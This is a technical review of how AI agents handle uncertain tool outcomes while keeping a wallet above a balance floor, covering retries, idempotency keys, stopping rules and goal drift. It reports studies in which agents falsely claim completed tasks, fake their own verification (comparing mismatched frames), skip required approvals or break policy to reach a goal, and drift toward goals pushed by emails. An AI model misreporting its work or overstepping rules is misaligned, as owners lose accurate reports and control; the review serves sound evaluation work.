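The paper's summary calls the reduction in duplicates significant in all tested settings, but two of the six p-values are above the usual 5% threshold, one of them only slightly. Duplicates were lower with the wrapper in all six comparisons, so it probably did reduce them in this simulator. The increase in success is significant only for the customer task in the high-fault setting.

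The comparison is also biased toward the wrapper, because the agent without it had instructions to retry failed calls without checking the state first and to leave out idempotency keys. An ordinary agent might have checked the state on its own.

The success figures also include runs that produced duplicates. At high fault on the customer task, the agent without the wrapper succeeded in 64% of runs and produced duplicates in 72%, so at least 36% of its runs did both. The task requires exactly one welcome message, but the printed postcondition checks the customer's status and activation time without counting messages. If any duplicate counted as a failure, the wrapped agent would score 80% instead of 100%, and the unwrapped agent would score at most 28%.

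A separate test, on the customer task at medium fault, compared three versions of the agent:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did no worse than the full method. If this test also used 25 runs per version, the gap between 80% and 72% is only two runs. The result may also depend on the choice of faults. In the paper's timeouts, the server has at least begun the action, so doing nothing is often right. An agent that never retries would do worse if the simulator also lost requests before they arrived. The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% for each version, which suggests that this test, unlike the main one, counted duplicates as failures.

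### A retry whose reply nobody reads

The printed algorithm has a fault of its own. In simplified form, it reads:

```
execute(action, key)
for i in 1 .. max_retries:
    response = get_response(action)
    if response is a clear success or failure: return it
    wait
    check = verify(postcondition)
    if check is true: return success
    if check is unknown: continue
    if check is false: execute(action, key)
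return failure
```

Suppose `max_retries` is 1, as in the experiment, and the first transfer request never arrives. The wrapper times out, finds that the postcondition is false and sends the transfer again. The loop then ends, and the wrapper returns "failure" without reading the second response. The second transfer succeeded and the wallet holds 132, but the model received "failure", so it may well request another transfer.

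The wrapper also returns "failure" after an "unknown" result when only one retry is allowed. The experiment scored success from the simulator's final state, so these wrong reports wouldn't necessarily have lowered the scores. The experiment may also have used different code from the printed version. A safer wrapper would check the postcondition again after the last attempt and return "unknown" if the outcome is still unclear.

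### When checking cannot settle the question

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. A hidden ledger recorded every effect across 25,930 runs. When a request had taken effect but its reply was lost, the six strongest models produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18%.

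Li also tested a verify-before-retry wrapper modelled on the one above, but without its idempotency keys. Among runs with faults, the share in which every required action happened exactly once hardly changed. It stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest of the four models in this test. The wrapper's large gains in the earlier experiment therefore probably reflect the behavior of an agent told not to check more than that of agents in general. Strong models are not careful in every setting, though. Li's tasks ended with a request to do everything exactly once, and without it duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

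Checking worked much less well when the first request was still on its way, which is the case closest to a pending blockchain transfer. The same six models then produced duplicates in 56% of runs, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve it. Suppose the transfer has no protection against repeats, and the agent always completes the top-up within ten minutes if the first request is lost. To do so, it must send a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, the agent sees the same timeout and the same balance of 82 for the first ten minutes, so it still sends the second request. Both take effect, and the wallet ends at 182. A longer limit has the same problem, unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take.

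*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem by distinguishing whether a reading is authoritative from whether it is final. The balance of 82 is a correct reading of the wallet, but it doesn't rule out a later arrival. The paper's controller considers every state that fits the evidence and blocks a retry that could cause a duplicate in any of them, however unlikely.

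Waiting before checking the result works well when there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. When delayed requests always arrived after 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved the exact result in 99% of Li's runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour achieved the exact result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. The expiry of a Solana transaction is one such limit.

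Being able to check whether an action went through can make duplicates more likely. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the unprotected actions they could look up, compared with 13% of those they couldn't. They trusted the lookup when they had one, and otherwise usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened. In another condition, the runtime told the model that it would verify before any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

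Automatic retries by the runtime did the most damage. Some client software repeats failed requests before the model sees any error. When Li simulated this, the share of runs with the exact result fell from 72% to 50%. *UndoBench* (2026) also reports severe duplication after lost replies, although its 5,760 runs cover only 12 independent groups of tasks.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to active is idempotent, but adding 50 to a balance is not. An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request to make it safe to repeat. The service stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without repeating the operation. In the double top-up, the second call would return T1, and the balances would stay at 132 and 449.

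Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified in two cases: a valid key protects it, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Their simulator tests each choice against the three explanations for an effect that isn't visible. For the wallet, the final operating balances would be:

| Agent's choice | First request failed | Still on its way | Succeeded, not yet visible |
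|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Retry with a new key | 132 | 182 | 182 |
| No retry | 82 | 132 | 132 |

Only a retry with the same key gives the right balance in every column. Li's results agree with this. After Li added key support to every service, the models attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

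Letting the model choose the key is risky. In one of the *RetryBench* tests, the prompt contained the valid key and a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A runtime that creates and stores the keys itself avoids the problem.

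The runtime also has to decide when two requests count as the same operation. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The same four values always produce the same short code when hashed. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is a period such as an hour. This works poorly for a standing goal, as two cases with one-hour buckets show.

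In the first case, the agent sends 50 at 10:05, which brings the wallet to 132. At 10:20 a bill of 50 takes it back to 82, and the agent correctly sends another 50. Both requests have the same agent, action, payload and hour, so they have the same key. The payment system treats the second request as a repeat and returns the old result, "completed", without moving any money. The agent sees a success, but the wallet stays at 82.

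In the second, the agent sends 50 at 10:59:50, and the reply is lost. The wrapper's own retry would reuse the same key. But if the wrapper reports a failure and the model requests the transfer again at 11:00:10, the wrapper computes a new key. The payment system treats this as a new request, and the balances end at 182 and 398.

Longer buckets make duplicates across a bucket boundary rarer, but they also merge more legitimate top-ups, so no bucket length fixes both problems. Suppose the first request comes at a random time and a new one follows d seconds later. If each bucket lasts B seconds and d is less than B, the chance that the new request falls in the next bucket is d/B. With a delay of 20 seconds, that is 0.6% for one-hour buckets and 33% for one-minute buckets.

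A better key identifies the decision to top up. When the agent decides to act on a low balance, the runtime creates a random identifier, saves it and uses it for every attempt at that transfer. It creates a new one only after it knows how that transfer ended. AWS advises developers to look up the key in a store of past results before executing anything, and to write to that store in a way that stops two parallel retries from both creating a record.

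Keys also expire. The services in *RetryBench* keep them for 24 hours, so an agent that resumes after a weekend can't rely on Friday's key. It first has to find out what happened to the transfer.

### Recovering after a crash

A saved key is useful only if the runtime still has a record that the transfer is unfinished. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a runtime that records each action in a permanent ledger before sending it. After a crash, the runtime queries the target system to find out what happened (a step called reconciliation). In 200 comparisons involving crashes and repeated requests, this runtime caused no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions caused 117.

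Xu then switched off only reconciliation. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had happened. For the wallet, the transfer would be made correctly and only once, but the agent would be unable to determine whether the floor is safe.

The full runtime was about one-seventh as fast as the simplest version, but it still handled three actions per second on the slower of two test machines, which is more than enough for a wallet. A more relevant drawback is that it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when faults kept it from saving evidence properly, because it doesn't mark actions complete without that evidence. The counts are also less independent than they look, since Xu replayed 96 stored model responses from 24 cases.

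One kind of action in Xu's tests resisted duplication even in the simpler versions. It changed a case's status only if the case still had the expected earlier status, so the target rejected the repeat. A payment system could do the same by accepting requests such as "send 50 to the operating wallet only if it still holds 82". After the first transfer, the wallet holds 132 and the second request fails. This works even if the retry arrives before the delayed original, as long as the payment system checks the balance and moves the money in one step. It doesn't work if a bill of 50 is paid from the wallet between the two requests, because that brings the balance back to 82.

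Other researchers want to treat a whole task as one transaction. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes an agent booking a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. Two bookings each succeed, but together they exceed the budget. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external actions and releases them only after checking them together. If the wallet agent requested two top-ups of 50 in one task, this check could catch the second before any money moved.

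A system may not be able to undo an action after releasing it. *Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state doesn't undo an email or a booking. The release is also an ordinary network request. If the reply gets lost, the transaction system can't determine whether the 50 has moved, and it needs a key or a reliable status lookup, just as the agent did.

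## Deciding whether the goal has been met

An agent that knows how each of its transfers ended still has to decide whether the floor is safe and whether to stop. Four separate things are involved: the balance is at least 100 or it isn't, the agent believes that it is or isn't, the agent reports one or the other, and the runtime ends the run or continues. In the clean six-cycle run, all four agree. They can also come apart:

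| What happens | Floor met | Agent believes it | Agent says so | Runtime stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes "accepted" to mean that the 50 has arrived | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent writes "I will now move 50" but makes no call | no | no | no | yes |
| The 50 arrives, but readings still show 82 | yes | no | no | no |
| The 50 arrives on the last permitted cycle | yes | no | no | yes |
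| The agent announces success and then keeps calling tools | yes | yes | yes | no |

Nobody can observe the agent's belief directly, so most experiments compare the state with what the agent says. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two stopping errors. In premature termination, the agent stops before meeting the required end conditions, as in the first two rows. In a termination miss, it keeps acting after giving its final answer, as in the last row. For the wallet, this could include making another transfer.

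### Why a maintenance goal never finishes

A single reading of 132 shows that the reach-once goal has been met, and later changes in the balance don't affect that. Good readings can't permanently confirm the never-below and restore goals, however many the agent collects, because the balance can still drop after the last one.

While the owner's instruction stands, the agent can't truthfully report that the goal is complete, but it can report that the balance was 132 at 10:04. A call to `finish` should end only that check and leave in place the timer or alert that starts the next one. If the runtime treats `finish` as the end of the assignment, the wallet is unprotected from 10:05 onwards. The assignment ends when the owner cancels it or when a give-up condition set by the owner is met.

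An agent can also mistake an earlier success for completion of its current task. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a simulated household robot that had to put objects on a shelf and then swap two of them. Some models refused to start a task because they treated it as already complete. Similarly, a wallet agent could skip today's top-up because yesterday's "top-up complete" message is still in its context.

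### How often agents claim a success that did not happen

A false success is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the recorded state shows it is not. To count false successes, researchers need to check the state without relying on what the agent says. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, compares the final state with the expected one and covers airline, retail and telecom tasks. AppWorld similarly checks whether the databases of personal apps, such as email and payments, contain the required changes.

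*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models from the public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failed runs (35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs), the agent claimed in its last message that an action had been completed.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
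| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The three columns on the right are shares of failures. False success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was around 30% to 35% for the two Claude models. How often a user would be misled also depends on how often the model fails. A model that fails 10% of its runs and claims success in 79% of those misleads the user in 7.9% of runs, while one that fails 40% and claims success in 25% of those does so in 10%.

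Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read its failed runs and found that the reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The labels are the weakest part of the τ²-bench figures. A program labelled a failed run as a false success if the last message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". It called 361 failures ambiguous because the message contained both kinds of phrase or neither. If all of those were false successes, the share of false successes would rise from 36% to 56%. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the program in 91.5% of cases, but it left out the ambiguous runs.

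The program can also misclassify an honest message. It would count "50 USDC has been sent, but the balance is still 82" as a false success. It would also count a true report of a wrong action, for example when an agent cancels a booking against the airline's rules and says so. The 616 cases may therefore include some accurate reports of wrong actions.

AppWorld avoids the problem of wording because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success". But the models are old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), and the figure covers only two of the four agent designs. The other two never recorded "fail", so their status could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. A wallet agent's `finish` tool could also never report failure, even if its schema offers both values.

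The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can operate the phone and check whether it works. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check reduces false success. However, telecom is the only domain with such a check, it has only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two domains in other ways.

Newer agents still make false claims, at least when they control robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and Codex 70.9%. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports much lower rates of false success claims for three other configurations: 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts. It calls this error an overclaim, and the opposite error, reporting failure after a success, an underclaim. Some of its attempts ran out of budget before the agent reported anything, which lowers both counts. Underclaims can be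 costly too, because if a wallet agent reports a successful top-up as failed, the next run may send another 50.

A false claim can also affect later tasks. The robot system built by Shaji and colleagues saved a report of each task, including the agent's verdict, and let the agent search these reports when it faced a similar task. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 judged that it had succeeded in every trial, although it failed about a quarter of its 306 attempts at the swap, so its memory contained failures recorded as successes. Results across models were inconclusive on whether this memory improved success rates, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrong verdicts are part of the reason.

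### Checks that agents set for themselves

Some agents falsely claim success because they don't check the scene. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims, and Codex 92.1%, without observing the scene again. Telling the agent which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but didn't increase the number of tasks the robot completed. Knowing the effect of each call, as discussed in the previous section, doesn't show that the calls together achieved the goal.

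Other agents check their work and still wrongly conclude that they have met the goal. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended in a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. The agents never saw the test that would decide the outcome, so each had to devise its own. In one run, the agent had to make a hardware design produce exactly the right picture. It removed the last mismatch by comparing frame 40 of the design's output with frame 60 of its own model, and took the absence of mismatches as proof that the picture was exact. In three of the runs, the agent noticed a real discrepancy but blamed it on something other than its own work.

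The wallet agent could do the same by checking that T1 has the status "completed". T1 may have that status even if the amount was in the wrong unit and the balance is still 82. The owner can prevent this by supplying the test, which here is a completed balance of at least 100 USDC in the operating wallet.

Asking the agent to reconsider is unlikely to help. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) took cases where six models had wrongly reported unfinished tasks as completed, and asked the models directly what stage each task had reached. All 820 answers repeated the error. Even when the researchers removed the earlier wrong report from the context, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time.

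### A second model as judge

An alternative is to have another model read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on τ²-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge gives each run a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

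The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640 when it read the conversation without the agent's last message and 0.576 when that message was included. It scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's own list of expected actions, so missing information about the task doesn't explain the low scores. The judges tended to accept confident language as evidence of completion, even though false successes contain it too.

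A much simpler classifier did better. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that few texts contain, and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. Versions of this classifier scored between 0.825 and 0.849 on tasks outside their training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The classifier's score may be inflated because it learned from the same kind of text that the labels came from. When Advani retrained it without the agents' last messages, its score fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. But the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. It also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples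 of each kind from the new domain, one version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83, but a single wallet may not produce that many false successes even over several years.

Two of the other comparisons unfairly favour the classifier. According to Advani, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, as were 58% of those the judge flagged. These figures are consistent only if false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes.

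The AppWorld comparison has a different problem. No judge scored above an AUROC of 0.54, while the classifier reached 0.95. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, but it had failed in every run, claiming success in some and honestly reporting failure in others. A perfect judge would therefore answer "no" every time, give every run the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5.

The τ²-bench result is still a good reason not to rely on a judge that reads only the transcript, though all five judges date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better. The evidence given to the judge also matters. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's when it saw only the last camera images the agent had received, which showed the state of the task and none of the agent's account of it. These figures don't measure how many genuine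 successes the same judge would reject.

### Progress reports before the end

Some runtimes must track how far a task has progressed as well as whether it is finished. Wang and colleagues added one instruction to the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag giving the current stage: needs information, ready to act with nothing changed yet, something changed but work remains, or completed. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the environment's state. It accepted either of the first two tags before the agent had acted, because the state is the same in both stages.

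Four of the eleven models that attempted all the tasks almost always left out the tag. The table shows how often four of the others gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as sent | 65.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
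| GPT-6 Astra, as sent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra got zeros because it wrapped all its replies in JSON, while the parser expected the tag at the end of plain text. Once a program had removed the wrapper, all 726 of the model's mid-task tags were correct. The zeros still matter to anyone connecting the model to a runtime with the strict parser, which would have received no usable report from it. The figures without the wrapper are more useful for judging what the model can do.

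GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 failed differently, by giving tags that were readable but wrong. Across the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the readable wrong tags named a stage the task had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. The models may have partly misunderstood the tags. An agent that has fixed one of three faults and is about to fix the second might reasonably call itself ready to act, although the instructions reserve that tag for before anything has changed. An agent can also give wrong tags and still do the work, as GPT-5.5 did when it completed one task after giving the wrong tag at both mid-task points. But a wrong tag would do harm in a runtime that acts on it. If the wallet agent reports "ready" after sending 50, and the runtime uses that report to resume after a crash, the agent may send the 50 again.

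Most of GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion occurred in two situations. Of the 135 points at which the task was complete, 18 came after the agent had handed the customer to a human, and 42 came before the customer had said anything to suggest that the problem was solved. The model reported completion at none of these 60 points, but did so at 65 of the other 75. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may read "completed" as "the customer's issue is resolved", though their only evidence is a keyword search of the customers' messages. A wallet provides no such confirmation, so a model that reads the word this way might keep reporting that the task is unfinished at a balance of 132. This is safer than falsely reporting success, but it means the runtime can't wait for the model to report completion before it stops.

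The wording of a tool result can also change what an agent reports, even when the state is the same. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues withdrew the tool needed for the last step of a task and stated that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. A model may have meant only that it had nothing left to do itself. The wallet agent also has nothing left to do when the reserve is empty, so the owner should not take a report of completion as evidence that the floor is safe.

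### Rules for stopping

Wang and colleagues reviewed 17 widely used programs for building agents and found that 13 let a signal from the model end the run. The signal can be a phrase in the text, a reply without a tool call, or a call to a special tool such as `finish`. Three programs end the run based on their own record of the task, and the documentation for the last one didn't make clear which method it uses. The 17 programs were chosen deliberately, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common each method is among all agent programs.

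τ²-bench has a mode without a customer, in which the agent's `done` call ends the run. In one such run, a GPT model had to restore a phone's data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 and called `done`, and the runtime stopped.

A separate experiment compared stopping rules on 12 scripted two-step tasks, with 576 runs per rule across eight models. A run stalls when the agent returns control to a user who has nothing to add.

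| Stopping rule | Task completed | Stopped for a missing tag | Stopped on a false claim | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stage tag in each message | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Stop when a message has no tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Runtime reads the state and prompts the model to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Same, and the prompt allows default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

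Under the tag rule, a missing tag ended far more runs than a false claim did. Reading the state eliminated both kinds of wrong stop, but by itself it completed no more tasks than the tag rule. The large gain in completed tasks came from a sentence telling the model to use defaults for anything it didn't know. The model's instructions also differed between rules, so the table doesn't show the effect of the stopping rule alone.

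For a wallet, permission to use defaults is dangerous, because the missing detail may be which account the agent is allowed to draw on. A runtime can send a more specific message instead:

```
when the agent calls finish:
    b = completed balance of the operating wallet
    if b >= 100:                record b and the time; end the run
    else if T1 is pending:      end the run; check again in 5 minutes
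    else if cycles remain:      tell the model "balance is b, floor is 100"
    else:                       alert the owner; end the run
    in every case, keep the regular timer running
```

The second branch keeps the model from sending another 50 while T1 is pending. The last line reflects the maintenance goal, since the next check happens whatever the result of the current one.

### The right state by the wrong route

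A test of the final state can also wrongly pass a run in which the agent reaches the correct state but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench. GPT-5 then judged each run on six questions, including whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described the policy correctly, done what it said it had done and reported data accurately. A run passed their stricter test only if it reached the correct state and GPT-5 found no violations.

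| Model | Airline, right end state | Airline, no violation either | Retail, right end state | Retail, no violation either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 68% | 16% |

Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the end state but lower on the stricter test.

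Some of the cases are less serious than the term suggests, because an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. In the airline tasks, policy breaches such as disallowed actions made up 35.1% of GPT-5's violations, 30.4% of Kimi's and 24.2% of Mistral's. Most of the others concerned what the agent told the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrongly calculated refund.

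Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They didn't do the same for the runs it had passed, so the number it missed is unknown. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs. The high confirmation rate is compatible with Advani's results because the judges had different tasks. A judge can find a sentence that contradicts a written policy using only the text it is given, but to decide whether a refund reached the database, it may need information that the text doesn't contain.

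The benchmark's simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, but the run could still count as a success by accident.

Corrupt success, where the agent reaches the goal by breaking a rule, may not show in the wallet's balances. Suppose the owner requires approval for any transfer above 40, and the agent sends 50 without asking. The operating wallet holds 132 and the reserve 449, the same as in the clean run. Only the record of calls and messages shows that the agent skipped the approval.

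### Three ways to check the wallet

The owner can rely on the agent's report, on a second model that reads the record of the run, or on a query that the runtime sends to the payment system. Each can miss something:

| Situation | Agent's report | Second model | Balance query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer accepted but not arrived, and the agent claims success | wrong | may accept the claim | returns 82, so the claim fails |
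| Transfer arrived, but readings are delayed | may say it failed | may agree | returns 82, so a real success fails |
| The 50 came from the payroll wallet | may omit this | can notice, if it has the owner's rules | returns 132, so the run passes |
| The agent skipped the approval | may omit this | can notice, if it has the owner's rules | returns 132, so the run passes |
| A bill reduces the balance to 92 after the check | out of date | out of date | out of date until the next query |

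For the floor itself, the balance query is the best of the three. It takes little compute, it doesn't depend on anyone's wording, and the runtime can repeat it as often as needed, but it has to test the right thing. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that a check that only confirms a record exists will pass even if only part of an action took effect.

If the query also reads the payroll wallet and the list of completed transfers, it catches the third case in the table. Ordinary code can catch the fourth as well, if the runtime records approvals and compares them with the transfers. A second model is more useful for rules that are hard to turn into code, such as whether the agent fairly explained to the owner why the reserve is nearly empty. The agent's own report is the weakest evidence that the floor is safe, but it may be the only explanation of what the agent was trying to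 do.

A query can also return a wrong result because of a fault in the software it uses. Automaton's funding code once returned the parent's balance instead of the child's, and a runtime that called the same function to check the agent's work would have received the same wrong number. The wallet's runtime should therefore read the balance from the blockchain without using the agent's `get_balance` tool.

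## How behaviour drifts over many cycles

A balance query can show whether one top-up worked. But a standing goal may involve thousands of runs, and an agent that has kept the wallet above 100 for a month can still begin to behave differently. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal that the owner set. People often use the term for any long run that goes wrong, although at least four separate faults can be responsible:

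| Fault | Wallet case |
|---|---|
| Another goal displaces the owner's | An accountant keeps emailing about the interest that the reserve earns. The agent leaves the operating wallet at 82 so that the reserve stays full. |
| An instruction goes missing | The owner said to use only the reserve. A summary omits this, and the agent takes 50 from the payroll wallet. |
| The agent's record goes stale | The agent's notes put the reserve at 449. Another program has since spent 440, and the agent plans next week's top-ups with money that is gone. |
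| A bounded goal becomes something to maximise | The wallet holds 132, and the agent sends another 50 every hour. Eight hours later the wallet holds 532 and the reserve 41. |

Different causes of drift can produce the same behaviour. An agent that does nothing about a balance of 82 may be following the accountant's advice or relying on an old reading of 132. To find out which, the owner needs the exact context the model had when it decided. The instruction may be missing from it, or a figure in it may be out of date. If the instruction is there and the figures are current, the model either pursued something else or didn't stop when it had enough. If the runtime logs only the calls, the owner can only guess which of these happened.

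### When another goal takes over

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio with a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the model read the latest prices and traded through tools. The context included news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, profit, but contained no instruction to switch to it.

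The drift score is the share of the available budget that a model invested in line with its goal when nobody pressured it, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A model that invested 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is 1. The experiment covered four models, with 20 random seeds each.

After 30 steps, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Greater capability didn't always help. In the profit version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted further than their smaller counterparts. Drift fell significantly in every case when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) stressed that this was the model's "one and only goal". While designing the tests, Arike and colleagues also found that emails appealing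 to the model's helpfulness, for instance towards pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. For the wallet, a polite request from an accountant is therefore a more realistic danger than a message saying "ignore the floor".

The models had more trouble when they had to switch goals. In a second test, they were told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Across models, failing to sell the old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones. A wallet agent could make a similar mistake if the owner raised the floor to 300 for payroll week, then lowered it to 100 and asked for the surplus back. The agent might stop topping up to 300 but never return the 200, and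 a monitor that inspects only new transfers wouldn't detect this.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, all of which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Then the researchers had GPT-4o mini run the first 30 steps, where it drifted, and gave its history to another model for the next 10. In a third test, they reversed the goal after 15 steps by rewriting the system prompt, without announcing the change in the conversation.

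| Model | Own history, under pressure | Inherited a drifted history | Goal rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | kept the goal | kept the goal | switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | kept the goal | drifted | switched |
| Qwen3-235B | kept the goal | drifted | followed the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | kept the goal | usually identified the goal, pursued it imperfectly | switched |

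Without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also followed the old goal after the rewrite. The inherited history came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have produced a different ranking. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and reported that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the environment.

Part of the drift may come from confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the inherited history only when the prompt stated explicitly that its budget included shares it already held. Testing how well models obey the system prompt wouldn't have predicted which ones would drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it still drifted.

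Inherited histories matter for agents like Automaton, which switches to a cheaper model when its credits run low. If the runtime keeps the conversation when credits recover, the stronger model continues from whatever the weaker one did. If an owner edits the floor in a settings file, the history still contains decisions based on the old floor. In both cases, the runtime could start a new conversation with the current instruction and fresh balances. Menon and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it removes the kind of inherited history that changed the models' behaviour in their experiment.

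Compaction, which replaces the agent's history with a summary, can make the displacement of the original goal permanent. If the agent has spent a week protecting the reserve's interest, the summary may list "keep the reserve full" as the task, and later runs will then start with the wrong goal.

### A floor treated as something to maximise

"Keep at least 100" sets no upper limit, so a wallet holding 532 satisfies it. The owner presumably also wants money left in the reserve, and each needless transfer costs a fee of 1.

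In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models could hold a quantity near a target when they were penalised for both too much and too little. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add, random changes moved the level up or down, and the model then saw the new level and its reward. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten trials of every task.

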